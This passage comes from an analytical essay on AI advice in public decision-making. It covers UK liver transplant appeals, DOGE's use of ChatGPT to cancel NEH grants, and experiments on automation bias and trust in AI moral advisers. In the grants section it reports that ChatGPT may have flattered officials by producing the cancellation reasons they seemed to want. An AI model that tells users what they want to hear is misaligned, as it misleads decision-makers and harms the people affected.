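Patients can already appeal a different decision, their exclusion from the transplant list. Since January 2011, the National Appeals Panel has considered patients who don't meet the standard criteria for joining the list. The patient's transplant center makes the case. Each of the other six centers has one vote, and the patient joins the list if at least four vote in favor. The panel normally decides within five working days, but centers have 12 hours to respond if the case is very urgent.

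Before putting a patient on the list, the panel looks for a better than 50% chance of surviving five years after the transplant with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also have either a more than 9% risk of dying from liver disease within a year, or a poor quality of life that treatment has not relieved and a transplant should improve. Once the patient is on the list, however, the score does not include quality of life.

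Between 2011 and 2020, centers made 149 appeals and the panel approved 128 (86%). It refused 19, mostly for people with cancers that were likely to return or spread. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant, and 90% of those were alive five years later. Most of the other 23 deteriorated, died, or came off the list for other reasons.

These results suggest that the standard criteria were keeping out some people who could do very well. They don't show that the panel was right about the patients it refused, since none of them had a transplant. Doctors also seem to bring only their strongest cases, since there are about 15 appeals a year, compared with more than 1,000 new patients on the list.

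The panel cannot change anyone's place in the ranking, and a patient it approves waits under the same rules as everyone else. Somebody like Meredith, who was contesting the score and not the entry criteria, had no case to bring to it.

Appeals against priority, which the review recommended, would be harder to judge. When a center votes to admit another center's patient, it adds a competitor for future livers, with a small and uncertain effect on its own patients. But moving someone up the ranking for a particular liver takes that liver from the patient who was first in line. Unlike NICE, though, the agency would know who stood to lose and could ask that patient's doctors to argue against the change.

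## Accepting AI output without judging it: the cancelled humanities grants

The American officials who used ChatGPT to help cancel humanities grants in 2025 could have questioned any of its answers, but there is no sign that they did. They had more freedom than British transplant surgeons, who can refuse a liver but cannot change the ranking of patients.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, pays for research, archives, museums and documentaries. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that January, cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Grantees and scholarly societies sued. The judge, McMahon (2026), describes what happened in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, based on the emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony that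 came out in the case.

### Three weeks from first meeting to cancellation

Expert panels normally review applications for NEH grants, staff make recommendations, a national council advises, and the chair decides. The agency rarely cancels a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of cancellations, all involving people who had broken the terms of their grants.

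In January 2025 the president ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. The NEH's own staff first went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, testified that the purpose was to identify grants the agency might cancel.

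DOGE sent two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who had no experience in government or in awarding grants. Before they met the agency's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the grants he disliked into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million still to pay, which he presumed the government could claw back.

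Fox then used ChatGPT on the grants that the agency's staff had rated not applicable. He gave it the short description of each grant from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then explaining briefly. Fox didn't define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. Fox copied the replies into a spreadsheet under the heading "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings to make the final lists.

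The words "at all" probably did as much damage as the missing definition. The agency's staff could rate a connection as low, but under Fox's question even the faintest connection counted as a yes. One of the flagged grants was for *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labor during the Holocaust. The rationale was that the film addressed gender-based violence and amplified marginalized voices. Another would have helped the Boston Symphony Orchestra digitize decaying tapes of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT's rationale was that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity, equity and inclusion.

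The first answer is a fair response to the question, and Fox defended it under oath. The second would apply to almost anything in a museum, and anyone who read it could have seen that. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have produced reasons to cancel grants because its users seemed to want them. That is possible, since chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear, but the question was so loose that it could have produced most of these answers without any flattery.

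### A "no" did not save a grant

DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants labelled as related to DEI. It cancelled several hundred more without that label, because they dated from the Biden years. Only about 40 grants from that period survived, and most were for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

In an email on 1 April, McDonald asked Fox to spare any project whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. ChatGPT's answer could therefore be grounds for cancelling a grant but not for keeping one.

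ChatGPT therefore probably changed the outcome for a few grants at most. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT may have excluded some projects from the 40 on it. Most of the others would probably have lost their money whatever it answered. Its answers served as cover at least as much as advice, because they mainly gave DOGE a written reason for each of hundreds of cancellations, far faster than anyone could have produced those reasons by reading the applications.

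The grantees never saw those reasons. The notices cited the president's agenda and "exceptional circumstances", so a filmmaker could not have known to dispute a sentence about marginalized voices. ChatGPT's part in the cancellations was missing from the 27 documents the government first gave the court as its record of the decision. It emerged only after McMahon ordered a proper search, which turned up about 3,700 more documents. Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition would have required the government to publish its reasons at the time, and it's hard to believe anyone would have been willing to publish the one about the Boston Pops.

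McDonald also did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. When lawyers later showed him some of the rationales, he readily agreed that they did not make sense. He could evidently have caught many of the errors in April, but he had little time and, in practice, no power. Fox told him that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later described that statement as a tactic to speed things up. DOGE staff then wrote the notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency.

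There were two failures of judgment. Fox adopted ChatGPT's answers without checking them, and the chair let DOGE use his name on decisions he had partly opposed. The chair's failure would have been just as serious even if DOGE had never used AI.

### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** The First Amendment forbids the government to withdraw a benefit because it dislikes the recipient's viewpoint, and DOGE had cancelled grants because it associated them with DEI.
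- **Equal protection.** DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria for choosing grants, which violated the Fifth Amendment.
- **Lack of authority.** Congress gave the power over these grants to the agency's chair, and DOGE had no legal power to choose which ones to end.

The government argued that it doesn't have to subsidize every kind of speech. The Supreme Court has accepted that argument where Congress itself limited what a program could pay for. But in this case Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities, and DOGE was treating that focus as a defect.

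McMahon says cancelling a grant for concert recordings can be viewpoint discrimination even though the recordings express no view about diversity, because the officials' motive matters even if they misread the project. The keyword list is also a problem for the government on equal protection. *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case summary from the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, points out that DOGE searched for some form of "Black" and "gay" but ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual".

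The government also suggested that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine, who excused her behavior by saying, "The devil made me do it." ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had selected it, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name any grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with a rationale. McMahon added that lawyers whose briefs cite cases invented by AI could make the same excuse, but most accept their punishment.

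This seems clearly right. If officials could avoid responsibility by passing decisions through a chatbot, they would have the most reason to automate their worst ones. Politicians can blame AI for unpopular choices in other ways, but this one failed in court.

The ruling is narrower than some coverage might suggest. It doesn't forbid the government to use AI to review grants, and all three grounds would probably have succeeded if a staff member had written the rationales. Because nobody at DOGE asked ChatGPT a sensible question, the ruling also doesn't show that it gives bad advice when asked one.

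McMahon declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to withdraw the notices, and barred it from ending the grants again on similar grounds. She did not order immediate payment, and the agency may still end a grant for lawful reasons specific to that grant. The government appealed on 6 July. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, told grantees that the government had to comply during the appeal and urged them to file their reinstatement papers by 13 July (ACLS (2026)). On 5 August, McMahon set aside 2.5% of the grant payments for possible lawyers' fees, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The plaintiffs had asked for 15%. The appeal was still pending in late August.

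The grantees who lost money could be identified, and they had colleagues and national associations that could sue on their behalf. Some had taken a year's unpaid leave because their grant required it. If an AI system advised on spreading small cuts across a whole population, nobody affected would be as well placed to find out what had happened.

### Do officials follow algorithms too readily?

Fox and Cavanaugh wanted cuts before they asked for advice, so we can learn little from their case about officials who have an open mind. Experiments are more useful here. Researchers have mostly looked for the problems of over-reliance and selective adherence. Over-reliance, which psychologists call automation bias, is following an algorithm despite signs that it is wrong. Selective adherence is following advice when it fits what one already believes.

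In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands follow algorithms more than human experts, and whether they follow advice more often when it matches stereotypes. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, alongside other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, found the same, but people followed advice from either source more often when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect.

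That last result is encouraging, but the experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade. Their design also compares algorithms with human experts, so it could miss people trusting both too much.

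Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found clearer evidence of selective adherence in *‘Just Like I Thought’*, an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers and a mock system for directing patrols. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment. Adding an explanation did not change their trust. Selective adherence protects the public from some bad recommendations, but it also means a good recommendation may not correct an officer who is wrong.

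These experiments used simple predictions or recommendations. A language model can also give arguments, and people may respond to those differently. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a city's budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Those who talked to a biased chatbot shifted their budgets in the direction of its bias, even when that was the opposite of their own politics.

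This is hard to reconcile with selective adherence. One possible explanation is that police officers have firm views about where to patrol, while few people have firm views about how to divide a city's budget. Another is that a chatbot can reply to objections, which the mock police system could not. If the lack of firm views made the difference, officials may be most open to influence on unfamiliar tradeoffs, where they most need an independent view.

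Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 21). The sample was small, but the result is worrying because the doctors could have ignored the advice.

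*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) found a similar drop among 758 management consultants. On a business problem chosen to mislead GPT-4, about 84% of consultants working alone reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using it. On other tasks, consultants worked faster and better with GPT-4. Newer models would make fewer of these mistakes, but people may not get better at noticing those that remain. Doctors and consultants aren't government officials, but officials under deadline pressure probably wouldn't do much better.

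### Why requiring a human may not help

Many governments respond to such problems by requiring a person to review the algorithm's output or make the final decision. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 of these policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

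Green objects that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and they often override it in the wrong cases. Green also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because a human reviewer reassures the public, lets the agency and the vendor describe the system as mere advice, and takes the blame when the system fails.

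Even an algorithm that only makes predictions can change value judgments that are meant to be left to people. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to decide on releasing defendants before trial or on giving people government loans for home improvements. Seeing an algorithm's forecast improved their own forecasts, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the loan task, they became more cautious and reduced government aid by 8.3%.

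The cancellation of the humanities grants would have satisfied a weak rule on human oversight, because people chose the tool and compiled the lists, and every notice carried the acting chair's name. A rule requiring meaningful review might have helped, but only if somebody outside DOGE could have enforced it.

Green would place the burden on the institution instead of the individual reviewer. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. This would delay useful systems while officials kept making their own mistakes, which nobody requires them to justify in this way, and the harm from delay will grow as AI advice improves. But testing whether reviewers catch planted errors is neither slow nor expensive, and an agency that refuses to do it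 has little basis for calling its reviewers a safeguard.

### When reviewers do catch errors

Human review sometimes works. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a computer's estimate of the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the computer's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

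These workers had information the score did not fully capture, including the call itself. They also handled one family at a time and had the authority to disagree with the score. At the NEH, Fox had the authority but had read only the short descriptions, and McDonald, who knew the field, had no authority.

It also matters whether people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did. People liked these versions least, so an agency that chooses software by staff preference will probably choose the wrong one.

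Explanations can even make matters worse. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people answers from a language model. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. A fluent sentence of under 120 characters gives a reviewer very little to check.

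*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they reported. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who favored it, while paying participants for accuracy made no consistent difference. The first finding suggests making it easier to disagree, but many offices require a written justification only from people who depart from the advice.

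Even good review has limits. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (a standardized difference of −0.23). The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. As AI advisers improve, officials who check their forecasts may therefore introduce more errors than they remove.

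Nearly all of these experiments use tasks with a right answer, so researchers can count mistakes. Painful tradeoffs also depend on value judgments, so they have no right answer of that kind. An official who is bad at catching errors in the forecast may still be the right person to question those judgments, but can do so only if the advice makes them explicit.

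## How people react to AI advice that endorses harm

An AI adviser that makes its value judgments explicit will sometimes have to recommend that some people lose so that others can gain more. In experiments, people say they trust AI moral advisers less than human ones, and they are especially wary of advisers who endorse killing one person to save several. But an AI system's moral advice tends to influence them about as much as a human's.

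### Distrust of AI advisers and of sacrifice

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of distrust, from four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first, 1,008 participants judged two moral dilemmas and read advice on each from either human experts or AI systems. In some dilemmas, one person's death was the means of saving others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding in a cellar. In others, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients into a room with one.

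Half the advice endorsed the sacrifice because it "would bring about better consequences overall". This is utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by the total good it does. The other half rejected the sacrifice because killing is wrong. The human and AI advisers gave the same justifications.

Participants trusted the AI advisers less, were less willing to rely on them for other problems, and said they would blame someone more for following their advice. The gap in trust was fairly small, with standardized coefficients of 0.12 in the first study and 0.29 in the second. People still tended to rate the AI advisers above the midpoint of the seven-point scale.

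Participants trusted both kinds of adviser less when they endorsed a death as the means of saving others. When the death was a side effect, participants trusted the advisers who endorsed it more, probably because about 70% of participants favored the sacrifice themselves. After accounting for whether participants agreed with the adviser, Myers and Everett found that endorsing sacrifice reduced trust slightly in both kinds of dilemma (about 0.09). Agreement had a much larger effect (0.48 to 0.58). Similarly, *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) found that people's own moral preferences affect their trust much more than the details of the dilemma do.

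Most painful tradeoffs in government are more like the hospital gas dilemma than the crying baby dilemma. When NICE refuses a drug, the patients' loss is a foreseen side effect of spending the money elsewhere, not the means of helping someone else. People may therefore react more mildly to an AI adviser that recommends refusing a drug than to one that recommends smothering a baby.

The second study, with 1,030 participants, added dilemmas about helping strangers. In one, a man could give his savings to an effective malaria charity or help a child at his son's school get a guide dog. Participants distrusted advisers who favored the strangers, but only because they disagreed with the advice. In the dilemmas about killing, some distrust remained even after accounting for whether participants agreed with the advice, and it was stronger toward human advisers than toward AI. Participants were also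 less surprised by utilitarian advice when it came from an AI. Myers and Everett suggest that AI could therefore raise options worth considering that a human adviser would avoid mentioning for fear of looking callous.

People may also want more impartiality from leaders than from friends. Myers and Everett describe an earlier experiment with 23,000 participants in 22 countries during the pandemic. Leaders gained trust when they supported sending medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good, but lost trust when they endorsed harmful measures for the greater good, such as mandatory tracing devices. Dividing a health budget seems closer to the medicine case.

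Agreeing with an AI adviser did not fully overcome the distrust. In both of the larger studies, participants who agreed with the AI's advice still expected to disagree with it more in future than they would with a human adviser. A few sensible recommendations might therefore do little to improve the reputation of a government's AI adviser. However, participants saw only one piece of advice from each adviser, so the studies can't show what effect a long record would have.

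### Consistency and the number of lives

The last two studies tested whether people distrust AI because they expect it to be erratic. In the larger one, 377 participants read about an armed man who will blow up a workplace unless an employee kills a colleague. They then compared four advisers on three versions of the story, without knowing which advisers were human.

| Adviser | Kill one to save 5 | Same choice, but a woman decides | Kill one to save about 1,000 | Trust |
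|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | No | No | No | Highest |
| Always accepts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| Responds to the number of lives | No | No | Yes | Middle |
| Responds to the decider's sex | No | Yes | No | Lowest |

Almost half the participants (48.5%) said the adviser who always accepted the killing was most likely to be an AI. They seem to expect AI to be rigidly utilitarian rather than erratic. This may have some basis, because *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

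Participants agreed with the third adviser about as much as with the one that always refused, but they trusted it less. This is awkward for governments, because an adviser on public policy ought to reconsider when 200 times as many lives are at stake, and any rationing body that compares costs with benefits has to do something similar. People may see that flexibility as a lack of principle.

### Taking intelligence for good motives

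People may also trust an AI adviser's values just because it is intelligent. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies, with 3,895 mostly British participants, of whether people think a more intelligent machine is also more moral. In one study, participants read about a breakthrough that raised the intelligence of either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom from very low to superhuman. The researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were.

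Participants reasonably expected the more intelligent AI to understand moral norms better. They also expected it to care more about fairness, helping others and avoiding harm. This expectation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. Trust in the AI rose sharply, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

An AI system can get better at pursuing its goals without the goals improving. The orthogonality thesis is philosophers' name for the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems have tended to match human moral judgments better, but they attribute this largely to safety training. The danger is that a government will trust an AI adviser's values because its forecasts are accurate. A system that predicts a drug's costs perfectly could still give too little weight to a year of life in pain.

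This is consistent with the earlier finding of distrust, because the first set of studies compared AI with humans, while this one mainly shows how reactions change as an AI becomes more capable. In one of the 2026 studies, participants trusted the highly intelligent AI as much as the human. But participants didn't consistently find a more intelligent AI less dangerous, and in some studies they found it more dangerous.

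### What happens when people read the advice

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) describes an experiment using the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one person or, in another version, pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed one of its answers to Americans who were considering the trolley problem.

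The advice changed people's judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Knowing that the advice came from ChatGPT made little difference. 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they thought they would have made varied with the advice they had read, so many had probably underestimated its influence.

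Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. This excluded people who had not taken in the advice, so its effect on an ordinary, less attentive reader may be smaller. But Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, also found that ChatGPT influenced decisions about as much as an expert did, though it did not influence every kind of decision. In Ikeda's two studies, with 1,925 participants, people who were more afraid of being wrong were more open to advice from either source.

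People also rate AI moral advice highly when they don't know where it came from. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged an AI system's advice to be more moral, thoughtful and correct than advice from the *New York Times* ethics columnist. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from the same column with advice GPT-4 wrote in the columnist's style. The raters included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, business students and members of the public. On average, the raters found the two sources about equally useful, and when they had to choose, they preferred the AI's advice 57% of the time.

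Meincke and colleagues then divided 642 people into three groups. Among those who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% wanted advice from a human expert over ChatGPT. Among those who read both pieces of advice with their sources labeled, 53.2% preferred the human's. Without labels, 46.3% did. The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is hard to interpret because the question also changed: the first group said whose advice they would want, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. Comparing the second and third groups avoids this problem, and suggests that labeling the sources raised the share who preferred the human's advice by about seven percentage points.

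Some of this evidence suggests that AI advice persuades people to avoid harm more easily than to accept it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) studied 6,896 people in 12 countries and found that they trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still moved toward the AI's advice. They moved more when the advice appealed to duties and rules than when it was utilitarian. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff had people decide, read advice and decide again. In sacrificial dilemmas, those who had first chosen the utilitarian option were especially likely to change their minds when the advice opposed it. If this holds for policy, AI advice might turn people against a painful tradeoff more easily than it persuades them to accept one.

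### How distrust and influence coexist

Part of the explanation is that trust ratings are relative. Suppose someone rates a human adviser 5 out of 7 and an AI adviser 4.5. They trust the AI less, but they may trust both enough to take their advice seriously.

People also seem to set aside their opinion of an adviser when given a specific recommendation. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 after finding a buyer who will pay $300. In the first study, 189 participants rated a human philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the advice had a similar effect whichever of the two it was attributed to.

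In the second study, 490 participants asked a chatbot for advice on other problems before seeing its advice on a moral dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to give useless answers to those first problems. One participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share and got suggestions about interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated this chatbot as much less trustworthy, but when it gave a sensible-sounding answer to the dilemma, they moved toward its advice about as much as people who had used the good version.

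The third study, with 663 participants, varied the reasons for the advice to break the promise. Advice that gave no reasons, only a description of the dilemma as filler, moved people about as far as advice with good reasons. When the chatbot argued that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price, people moved about 7 points away from the advice on a 100-point scale. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing is obviously wrong. They also note that Krügel and colleagues found in 2026 that adding a justification made no difference in a sacrificial dilemma.

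Most participants in that third study said the chatbot had not affected their answers. If people don't notice the influence, they have little reason to guard against it, and a "written by AI" label will not protect them much. Polls showing that the public distrusts AI are therefore weak evidence that its advice won't affect public opinion.

People may not accept a government decision based on AI advice, even if such advice persuades people in studies. A study participant reads a few sentences about somebody else's problem and gives a rating on a slider, whereas a patient who has just lost access to a drug has already formed a view, and is more likely to look for flaws in the advice than to check whether it seems good enough.

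### Taboo and tragic tradeoffs

How people react to a painful tradeoff also depends on what they think officials are trading. The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguishes taboo tradeoffs from tragic ones. In a taboo tradeoff, someone weighs a sacred value, such as a child's life, against an ordinary one, such as money. In a tragic tradeoff, both values are sacred, as when a doctor can save only one of two children. People find tragic tradeoffs painful but legitimate, while they can be outraged that someone even considered a taboo one.

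Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a boy's liver transplant and spending the money on other hospital needs. People thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, even one who then saved the boy. In another version, the administrator had to choose between two sick children, and people thought better of one who took a long time and found the decision hard.

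Visible reluctance helps only if people already see the choice as tragic. A committee deciding whether a cancer drug is worth its price may look worse the longer it deliberates, because the public sees it weighing lives against money.

For a health service with a fixed budget, the tragic description is usually more accurate. An AI adviser could report that the invented drug described earlier costs £60,000 per QALY, which is above the threshold, or that funding it would give these patients 500 QALYs while other patients would lose 2,000. Both statements follow from the same figures, but the second makes clear that some patients lose out whichever option is chosen. The second would be misleading, though, if the treasury planned to keep the savings, because officials really would be trading health for money.

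It is harder for an AI adviser than for a person to show reluctance. Myers and Everett cite an earlier finding that when someone endorsed a sacrifice, people distrusted them less if they said the judgment had been very difficult. An AI system could say the same, but this would be poor evidence of care, since a developer could have the system say it with every recommendation. Tone may still matter. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which trust depended less on whether an AI seemed friendly or logical than on whether its style suited the severity of the situation. For example, people would presumably react badly to a cheerful recommendation to close a children's ward.

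### When people accept AI in public decisions

Some studies cover decisions closer to those governments make. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, surveyed 172 people in the UK. About 69% found it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers, and 73% said AI use would not make them less likely to donate their own. Respondents cared more about accuracy, impartiality and consistency than about empathy or being able to understand the decision.

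This response is much more favorable than the trolley experiments would suggest. One reason may be that a shortage of livers is plainly tragic, because someone will miss out no matter who decides. But the survey was a small pilot of members of the public, not patients on a waiting list. Sarah Meredith, the young patient who discovered the UK's liver score by accident, cared a great deal about understanding it.

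Acceptance also depends on who makes the final decision. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) found that people objected to machines making medical, legal and military decisions, even when the results were good. Limiting the machine to advice made it more acceptable. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) found a similar pattern among 572 people. Participants tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate, but they rated the process and results of politicians working with AI about as highly as those of politicians working alone.

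These results support using AI to advise officials rather than to decide for them, provided that the officials actually make the decisions. Respondents judged a description in which a person was in charge, but the cancelled humanities grants showed that a person can be formally in charge without making the decision.

### From hypothetical dilemmas to a real policy

Most of these participants came from paid online panels, often in Britain or the United States, and their answers had no consequences for anyone. The researchers usually measured opinions within minutes of the advice, and Landes and colleagues suspect that the changes they saw may not last. Several experiments used versions of ChatGPT or GPT-4 from between 2022 and 2024. Newer systems probably produce better arguments, so the results may understate how persuasive AI advice is now.

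The experiments also leave out politics. Most people would probably hear about an AI adviser's recommendation through campaigners and the press, as they did with NICE's refusal of kidney cancer drugs in 2008, and opponents would choose which sentences to quote. The AI's authorship might matter far more to people reading a hostile headline than to people answering a survey.

Few researchers have studied how citizens respond to AI advice on a real policy that affects them. A health service could start with a public consultation in which all respondents get the same reasons for a proposal, but only a random half are told that an AI system helped draft it. The difference in objections between the two groups would show how much people minded the AI's involvement. To learn whether people accepted the decision, researchers would need to follow the patients it left worse off.

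## Whether governments should defer to a reliable AI adviser

Most experiments on AI advice test how people react to a few sentences from a chatbot with no track record. A government's AI adviser might have published forecasts for years, most of them accurate. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who researches how advanced AI could change society, argued that such advisers could make governments far more competent. His argument is persuasive for questions of fact but weaker for painful tradeoffs.

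### Shulman's argument

The argument depends on four claims:

1. AI advice can become very accurate, and people with opposing interests can verify that it is.
2. Its record will become widely known.
3. Leaders who ignore the advice will look negligent when things go wrong.
4. Leaders who make sound but unpopular decisions can cite the advice and escape some of the blame.

Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which he says did more than $10 trillion of damage. He suggests that local officials in Wuhan may have played down the first cases to protect their careers. They could have followed a trusted AI adviser's recommendations and been safe from blame. In the United States, the federal public health agency botched its own test while preventing others from testing. The president could have learned from an AI adviser how much harm that delay would do, including how many votes he would lose.

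He also thinks the US government should have spent at least ten times as much on making vaccines before the trials had finished. Officials were afraid of paying for a vaccine that didn't work. Suppose an early order costs $1 billion and has a 60% chance of producing a vaccine that saves $10 billion. On average the order gains $5 billion, but there is a 40% chance that the vaccine fails and the press reports that officials wasted a billion dollars. If a trusted adviser had published those odds, officials could point to them after a failure, and anyone who had refused to place the order would have to explain why.

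### How accurate AI forecasts are

AI forecasting has improved quickly. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. An 80% forecast for an event that then happens scores 0.04, and lower is better. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that the best language models scored 0.017 points worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and projected that the models would catch up around November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July, earlier than projected, that several models had matched superforecasters on its ongoing test.

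Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The firm sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest here, but the point is fair. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that AI does best on questions that extend an existing data series. In April, superforecasters still led by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction markets. Even so, it seems reasonable to assume that AI advisers will soon forecast at least as well as the best people, if they don't already.

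Policy advice is harder to check than these forecasts. An adviser has to predict, for example, what will happen if the government closes schools and what will happen if it doesn't, and nobody can observe both. Shulman acknowledges a related problem: history provides few independent cases. A model can learn from the careers of a million workers, but there is only one world economy. He suggests training models on old data and testing whether they can predict what came next. That would help, though an excellent record of predicting wheat harvests would still be fairly weak evidence that a model could give good advice about the first pandemic in a generation.

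People must also be able to trust that the adviser is honest. Shulman suggests that political rivals each build or audit their own models. If models from the left and the right gave the same answer, voters who couldn't follow the technical details would have reason to believe it, just as they can accept plate tectonics because scientists of every religion do. This is a good idea, but agreement is strong evidence only if the models make their mistakes independently, and models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

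### Whether leaders would look negligent

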